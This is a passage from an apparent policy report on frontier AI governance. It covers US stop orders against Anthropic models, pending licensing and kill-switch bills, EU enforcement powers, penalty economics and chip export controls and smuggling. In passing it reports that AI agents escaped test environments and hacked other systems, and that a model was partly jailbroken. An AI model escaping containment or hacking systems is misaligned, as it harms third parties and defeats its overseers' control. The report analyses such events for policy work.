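The government's order was also poorly suited to the danger. It banned only foreigners from using the models, although an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The ban became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic's American staff could still lawfully use both models, so the order did not prevent the company from using them to develop their successors.

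On 30 June the government lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. That phrase does not give other developers a standard to test their own models against.

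### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had meanwhile been preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said it was doing this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

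This request went further than the executive order's plan, which provided for government review before trusted partners got a model but not for a second wait before public release. The framework was not due until August, so OpenAI had no agreed procedure to follow.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Under such a ban, AISI could lose the early access that let it find the weakness in Fable 5.

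Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article that calls this system licensing in all but name. Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that no company can treat a request as voluntary after seeing it. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted similarly against Mythos, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

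The article calls the June ban a stark contradiction of the executive order. That reading goes too far. The order's licensing clause limits only what its own section authorises, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department was using one of those powers, or believed it was. But the Center for American Progress is right about the practical effect on OpenAI, which waited for approval that no published rule required.

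The episode is strong evidence that a government can quickly take a model offline when a domestic company runs it on its own servers. It is weaker evidence for licensing, because nobody outside the government knows what either company had to do to get its model cleared.

### Four bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had several proposals before it for putting such powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act.

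| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Required | No general licence, but Commerce can block a release | No general licence, but the government can block a model | Not its purpose |
| Safety standards | Applied through approval | Binding, set by the government | No binding federal standards | Companies must be able to shut a model down |
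| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Not its purpose |
| Emergency powers | Block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can order a halt | Block dangerous models | Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| Status and start | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Halting orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Introduced in July 2026 and later revised | Announced in July 2026 |

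The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in holding developers responsible for harm, because it would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a developer would be liable if its agent broke into another company's computers, even if nobody had told it to. The bill would also include civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that opted in could enforce them.

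Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses internal deployment and the speed of development. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them in their own work. CAISI could also require companies to state and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A deliberate slowdown would need this kind of power, but using it would depend on measures of capability that developers cannot easily manipulate.

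The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a problem from June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models, according to the office of Rep. Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors. A law written for the purpose could let officials order a shutdown directly, for users of every nationality. The order would still work only on copies that the company controls.

#### Private or government testers

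Two of the bills rely on private organisations to examine developers, which has prompted debate about who is best able to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation defends the FRONTIER Act's use of private verifiers, arguing that the industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. The verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough, and the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner article adds that the government cannot run the tests itself because nobody has invented them yet.

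The Institute for Security and Technology notes that only about five companies work at the frontier, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This seems the stronger argument for now, because a competitive market makes little sense with so few customers, each of which could take away a large part of a verifier's income. The argument would weaken if the law covered many more developers, as it might if efficient training methods spread.

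#### How much danger justifies a stop order

Anthropic has also proposed a bill with a high threshold for government action. Politico obtained the confidential draft, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale SB 53 treats as catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

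On the public evidence, the June order against Fable 5 would probably not have met this test, because a partial jailbreak that sometimes produced several steps of an attack falls far short of an imminent billion-dollar loss. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in the threshold. That does not make the threshold wrong, since a low one would allow officials to withdraw almost any capable model.

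The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the number of deaths. A model that could help to design a weapon might pose a grave risk for years without any particular attack being close. A company might also publish a model's weights before anyone had evidence of a planned attack, and an order issued after publication would come too late. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses the same figures but, like SB 53, requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The Act's definition includes risks from developing, storing, using and releasing a model.

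#### Prospects

Earlier bills show that agreement on a general idea has not been enough. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require testing by the Department of Energy before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a separate kill switch bill, but *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills.

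The long-running dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws has become less of an obstacle. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, but none of the three main bills in December would displace stronger ones. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, however, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

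### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission already has many of the powers that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through appointed experts, and fine developers that break the rules or refuse access. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

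The Commission has a stop power rather than a licensing power, so a developer must notify and report to it but does not have to wait for approval. The AI Act lets the Commission impose new safeguards after an evaluation only if there is a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which puts the burden of proof largely on the regulator. The power also covers only the European market, so the Commission could keep a model from European customers but could not stop a training run in Texas.

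The first serious test may be close. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to an October article in The Next Web, the Commission had already asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, and some lawyers argued that the act's research exemption covered such testing.

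The lawyers have a good textual argument, since the exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market. If the agents were running unreleased models, their mistakes seem to belong to that stage.

The Commission could respond in at least two ways. It could argue that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent inside another organisation's computers is in the real world. However, the act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, which does not fit an accidental escape well. The Commission could also argue that a developer's duties cover the whole life of a model, so an internal version of a product already on sale is not a separate research project. This argument seems more promising, but it depends on how closely the escaped model resembled one that Europeans could buy. If both arguments fail, the Commission's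 powers would not apply to some of the most dangerous things a developer does until the model is nearly ready for sale.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

To deter a violation, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from the violation. The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about crime famous in 1968. "Detection" here means discovering the violation, proving it and collecting the fine. If all three happen in only one case in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the gain.

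California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $185 million a day.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with constant sales, 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. But the act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, so the maximum is much smaller relative to current revenue for a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had matched that, the largest possible fine in December 2026 would be $168 million, less than one day of revenue at the latest rate. If every quarter brought in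 $17 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

Suppose Anthropic could gain $100 million in profit by skipping a required test and releasing a model four weeks early. That is an invented figure, equal to about 2% of its revenue over four weeks. The chance of detection needed to make this a bad bet would be:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
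| FRONTIER Act (July version), one violation lasting four weeks | $28 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU, turnover at the rate of late 2025 | $168 million | 60% |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 27% |
| EU, turnover at the rate of late 2026 | $2.04 billion | 5% |

These figures assume the largest possible fine, which regulators rarely impose. A single act may also count as several violations, which would raise the American totals. A company can gain or afford to lose less than its revenue suggests, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Even with these caveats, a $1 million ceiling is far too low for any violation that saves a leading developer a few days.

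A low maximum fine is still useful for rules that cost little to obey. Publishing a safety framework might take a few staff several weeks, and a company is unlikely to risk a public lawsuit to save that expense. SB 53 mostly contains duties of this kind, so its penalties may suit it better than their size suggests, but they would be too low for a law that required companies to delay a product.

Delay weakens fines further. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into Meta's transfers of personal data in August 2020 and imposed a €1.2 billion fine in May 2023. At that pace, a case the Commission opened in December 2026 would end in September 2029. By then the company might have released several more generations of models, though the fine could be much larger if its turnover had grown.

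Lawmakers can strengthen deterrence by changing how fines work or whom the law punishes. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, would impose a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A law could also take away the profit from a violation and then add a fine, so that a company could not profit if caught. Or it could make executives personally responsible. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for safety reports would have more effect than a fine on an executive whose company can pay any amount, but prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew.

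Stop orders can deter more than fines because they stop a company from earning money from its model. If a model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, each day offline would cost the company about $18 million, 18 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June would cost more than $330 million. The company would also lose customers who could no longer rely on the model. The risk of such losses may be why OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6 even though it faced no threat of a fine.

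### The limits of US law

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and an executive order cannot create new ones. Lawmakers have doubted for some time that existing powers are enough. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, would have recorded a finding that the government might lack authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

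Export law gives the Commerce Department its best claim to authority. The department can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the country (a "deemed export"). A model's weights could plausibly count as technology, but a customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers. In 2009 the department advised that giving foreign customers the use of a company's computers is not in itself an export. Officials could reply that some answers, such as instructions for an attack, are themselves controlled technology. The June order ended before a court could decide the question.

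A company that wanted to challenge such an order would also face a procedural barrier, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Companies can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute, but not simply that it is unreasonable. The exemption lets the department act within hours, and may make negotiation more attractive to a company than a lawsuit.

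The major questions doctrine could limit the government further. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. A general licensing system for frontier AI would surely be such a matter. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the court ruled that a law giving the president emergency powers over imports did not allow him to impose tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

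The government can answer that Congress deliberately wrote export law in broad terms, and that judges usually defer to the president on national security. This argument would probably be enough to defend a temporary order about one model with a known weakness, but it would be much weaker as a defence of a permanent system requiring every developer to get approval for every release. A statute such as the MONITOR Act would largely remove this problem, because Congress would have given explicit authorisation.

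Even Congress must respect the First Amendment's protection of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before anyone speaks. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules and the rehearing never took place.

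Model weights are less like speech than source code is, because people can read and discuss source code but can't read a trillion numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers might be upheld for the same reason, but one that depended on the political views in the model's answers almost certainly would not. Whether a model's answers are protected speech is also unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

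If courts treated models as speech, licensing could lose its main advantage. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof. The court later held that permit rules that do not depend on the content of speech do not need these protections, so the result would depend on whether judges thought a test for dangerous abilities regulated content. A developer that publishes its weights has a stronger free-speech claim than one that sells access, because the licensing rule would forbid publication itself without approval. Advance approval could therefore be hardest to defend for open-weight models, which a stop order cannot recall after release.

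## Tracking chips and rented computing power

Stop orders and fines work only against developers the regulator knows about. To find the others, a government has to track something every frontier developer needs and cannot easily hide. Large numbers of specialised chips are the best candidate. A government can try to control these chips when they are made, sold, installed in data centres or rented to customers.

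### Why chips are easier to control than software

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but very few factories can make the best chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals at the leading edge in 2023. Barnett points out that a handful of suppliers provide the fast memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

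US law can apply to these chips even though most are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, including practically every advanced AI chip.

Large clusters also need a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes use. The grid operator will notice such a customer but can't tell from the meter whether the computers are training AI or forecasting the weather. Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power use raises a false alarm.

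Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than chips already sold. Chips that smaller buyers have resold, moved or hidden are the hardest to find. He also warns that governments expecting an international ban might stockpile chips before it begins. If they did, a register that started late would miss the most important chips.

### At the factory and the point of sale

A state could require manufacturers to give every AI chip a unique identity and report who bought it. Later owners would report each resale, move and disposal, much as nuclear plants account for their uranium. Ansari rates such a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The registry would record only what owners reported, so someone would still have to check where the chips actually were.

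Chipmakers also need to know who their real customers are. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and found a chip that TSMC had apparently made for another Chinese customer. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and Huawei had obtained them all. They were less powerful than Nvidia's best, but this one failure probably involved more chips than a year of smuggling.

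US rules now presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption for chips from designers it has not approved.

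An export licence is the government's main chance to refuse a sale. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, at first presuming that it would deny licence applications. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case since 15 January 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists conditions for these sales. An exporter may send at most half as much total processing power as American customers receive. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote use, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

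These conditions give the bureau useful information before the chips leave, but afterwards it relies largely on the buyer to keep its promises. The cap is also generous, because it limits how much computing power China gains relative to the United States but would still allow enough for many frontier training runs.

Unclear rules can leave a gap in export controls even without smuggling. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a broader set of licensing rules, and some sellers apparently became unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200,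 without licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the bureau did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force.

### Checking where the chips went

In an end-use check, an official visits a buyer before or after a shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and has the goods. The bureau has few people for these checks. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff to cover every controlled product, from chips to aircraft parts. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) found that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

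Suppose that region had 2,000 sites with controlled chips and the officer visited two a week, or about 100 a year. That would cover 5% of the sites annually. If the officer chose them at random, the chance of visiting a given site would be about 10% within two years (1 − 0.95^2) and 40% within ten. To have a 50% chance of visiting each site within two years, the bureau would have to inspect 29% of them every year.

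Random sampling works much better for checking chips within a site than for choosing which sites to inspect. If a buyer's records list 10,000 chips but it has secretly sent 1,000 of them to China, an inspector who asks to see 50 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing. A government with few inspectors should therefore choose sites based on evidence, such as odd trade records or a tip, and then sample the chips at random.

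Both calculations hold only if the site is on the inspector's list and the inspector can recognise a real chip. A random sample of known sites will never include a secret one, and American prosecutors allege that smugglers have deceived inspectors about whether chips were real.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. Nvidia usually sells chips to server manufacturers rather than directly to such companies, and Megaspeed bought the finished servers (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*).

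| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | US government begins investigating whether Megaspeed is diverting chips to Chinese customers |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June or July 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department puts Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist |
| 8 December 2026 | Prosecutors announce charges that link Megaspeed to smuggling |

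Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted that smuggling occurs. In a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, according to a statement by Representative Gregory Meeks quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". Both admissions were about smuggling in general. In his prepared statement for the House, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But he told the senators that Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed after it refused to let Nvidia's staff look inside some boxes.

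News organisations have reported more than Huang has admitted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off. At an assumed $50,000 each, $787 million would buy about 16,000 chips, enough for a training run at the lower end of Barnett's range for frontier models. The imports do not show that the chips went on to China, and Nvidia's block was a company decision that did not legally bind other sellers.

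The criminal charges go further but remain unproved. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, had been charged with conspiring with two men whom prosecutors had charged in March, including Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), they also allege that the scheme used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone.

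Liaw is awaiting trial, and the Justice Department describes the other two defendants as fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). All three defendants are individuals, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang. The department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

The government was slow to act on its suspicions, whatever a jury decides about them. It blacklisted Megaspeed about 30 months after the investigation began and about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, which the bureau can use to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Sending such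 a letter to every server maker might have stopped the later imports with little effort.

The Senate committee wants to know why none of this happened sooner. At the hearing, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

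The case also shows the limits of relying on sellers. Nvidia's staff noticed the closed boxes, but its sales passed through so many hands that Huang attributed the smuggling to the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Huang has also acknowledged a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, though he says he did not believe she was an agent. Even if he is right, a company is badly placed to investigate a customer with a personal tie to its chief executive.

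### How much gets through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The CNAS report estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The low figure would barely be enough for one frontier training run, while the median would be enough for several if the chips were all in one place. Even the median is well below the computing power that each leading American company had a year later, which was equivalent to between 600,000 and 1.7 million H100s.

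The court cases suggest that smuggling is a substantial business. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* valued the servers in the original March case at billions of dollars. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a separate alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. But these cases include only schemes that investigators found, so we can infer little from them about how many went undetected.

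Other researchers are less worried. Ansari cites Haydn Belfield's assessment that the controls have been "mostly successful" and that most experts consider diversion small. This is compatible with the CNAS estimate if the aim is to keep China's total computing power below America's, but 140,000 missing chips would be a serious failure if the aim is to prevent even one hidden training run.

### Registering clusters and watching their use

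After chips reach a data centre, a government can require the owner to register the site, report major changes and admit inspectors. Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. The difficult decision is how large a cluster must be to require registration.

The repealed US executive order of 2023 set its threshold for reporting computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on which of the chip's maximum speeds is used. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster of 10,000 could do it in 29 days without reaching the order's threshold. To know about every site that could do this within a year, a government would have to register clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips, including those of many universities and ordinary businesses. Better algorithms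 would lower that number further, and a developer able to spread training over many small sites would weaken any rule based on cluster size.

Registration shows officials where computing power is but not how it is being used. Software can help by analyzing patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if training jobs were rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

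### Renting American chips from abroad

A Chinese developer doesn't have to smuggle chips if it can rent them in another country. This was largely legal until November 2026, and the earlier dispute over Fable 5 showed that US export law was not written with remote use of computers in mind. A rule that the bureau published on 19 November, effective immediately, avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental service.

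According to Morrison Foerster, companies now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Sales to companies with an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

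The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the bureau, with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. This suggests that other parts of the administration had lost patience with the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau and will still have to enforce the rule.

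According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips. A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Less frequent releases alone would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, a large change for a company whose best model was 93 days behind in early December.

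This is a forecast by a company with an interest in how people view the controls, and the rule is too new to have a track record. But the forecast fits earlier evidence. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Controls can also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip industry, while very lenient ones allow constant evasion.

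The rule will work only if data centres know who their customers are. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in a third country whose owners are hard to trace. In a know-your-customer check, the provider establishes who the buyer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing power for. Ansari rates these checks as near-term and describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would protect customers' privacy. The provider would count the hours each customer uses, without looking at their data or code, and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. Training to 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 hours, so a first warning might come at 3.5 million. A customer could stay below that by renting from several providers, so providers would have to report to a common authority.

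### What customer checks have achieved in banking

Banks have applied know-your-customer rules for decades, with discouraging results. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?*, put the worldwide figure at less than 0.1% and estimated that banks and other businesses spent more than a hundred times as much on compliance as the authorities recovered.

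The checks also produce more reports than investigators can use. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Staff who fear a penalty for missing something have good reason to report anything unusual.

A bank can also decide that careful checking costs too much. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to commit money laundering and other offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left some $18 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years while tightly limiting its compliance budget. A cloud company with expensive, idle chips would be similarly tempted to accept a questionable customer.

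Recovery rates understate what the rules achieve, because they do not count crimes that the checks deterred or money that launderers had to move by slower routes. Cloud providers should also have an easier job than banks, which have to spot suspicious payments among millions of ordinary ones. Few customers rent thousands of chips for weeks, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. It can also cut off a customer partway through a training run, before there is a finished model to recover.

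A banking system still functions if its customer checks miss many money launderers, but if checks on rented computing power miss one customer who trains a catastrophically dangerous model, stopping the other 99 may not help much. These checks are therefore worthwhile as a way to slow foreign developers and catch careless ones, but they cannot enforce a halt on their own.

### Chips that prove where they are

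Location verification would let a government check where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, since the network might be busy, so the system needs servers in many places.

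Ansari rates the software version as near-term. He cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had already built optional software that could show which country a chip was operating in.

This check would have helped against the scheme that prosecutors describe, because a replica server has no genuine chip to sign the message. But someone who extracted the key from a real chip could sign the message somewhere the chip isn't. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not flag a Chinese company renting a server in Malaysia.

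The best-known proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location verification on controlled AI chips before export, starting 180 days after the bill became law, and require exporters to report signs of diversion or tampering. On 3 December 2026 Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The main obstacle was getting President Trump's approval.

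### Chips that need permission to run

A hardware-enforced licence would go further by requiring the chip to get a new digital permit from time to time. Without one, the chip would slow down or stop. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose permit has expired runs at 1% of its normal speed. A government could then disable smuggled chips by not renewing their permits, even if it did not know where they were.

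Another design, by James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, and each can shut off something the chip needs. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have enough room for protection against physical attacks.

His ratings show how far the strongest measures are from use:

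| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Export controls, inspections, cloud billing records, rough power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer checks, chip registry, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, remote disablement |
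| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a working system | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

No chip can resist every attack by someone who has it in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that it doesn't need to. For companies and criminals, breaking the protection only has to cost more than obeying the rules. A state with specialist laboratories could defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so for thousands, one at a time, would be impractical. He sees a greater danger in the possibility that a state might plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip from a production run.

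The political objection may be harder to overcome. Other countries would be buying computers that Washington could switch off, and its June order against Anthropic's models has already shown how suddenly it can cut off foreign users. Sharing control of the off switch among several governments might reassure buyers, but no one has designed such a system in detail.

Hardware licences would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, they would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Until then, governments will have to rely on export licences, inspectors and sellers' honesty.

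## Criminals, thieves and freely released models

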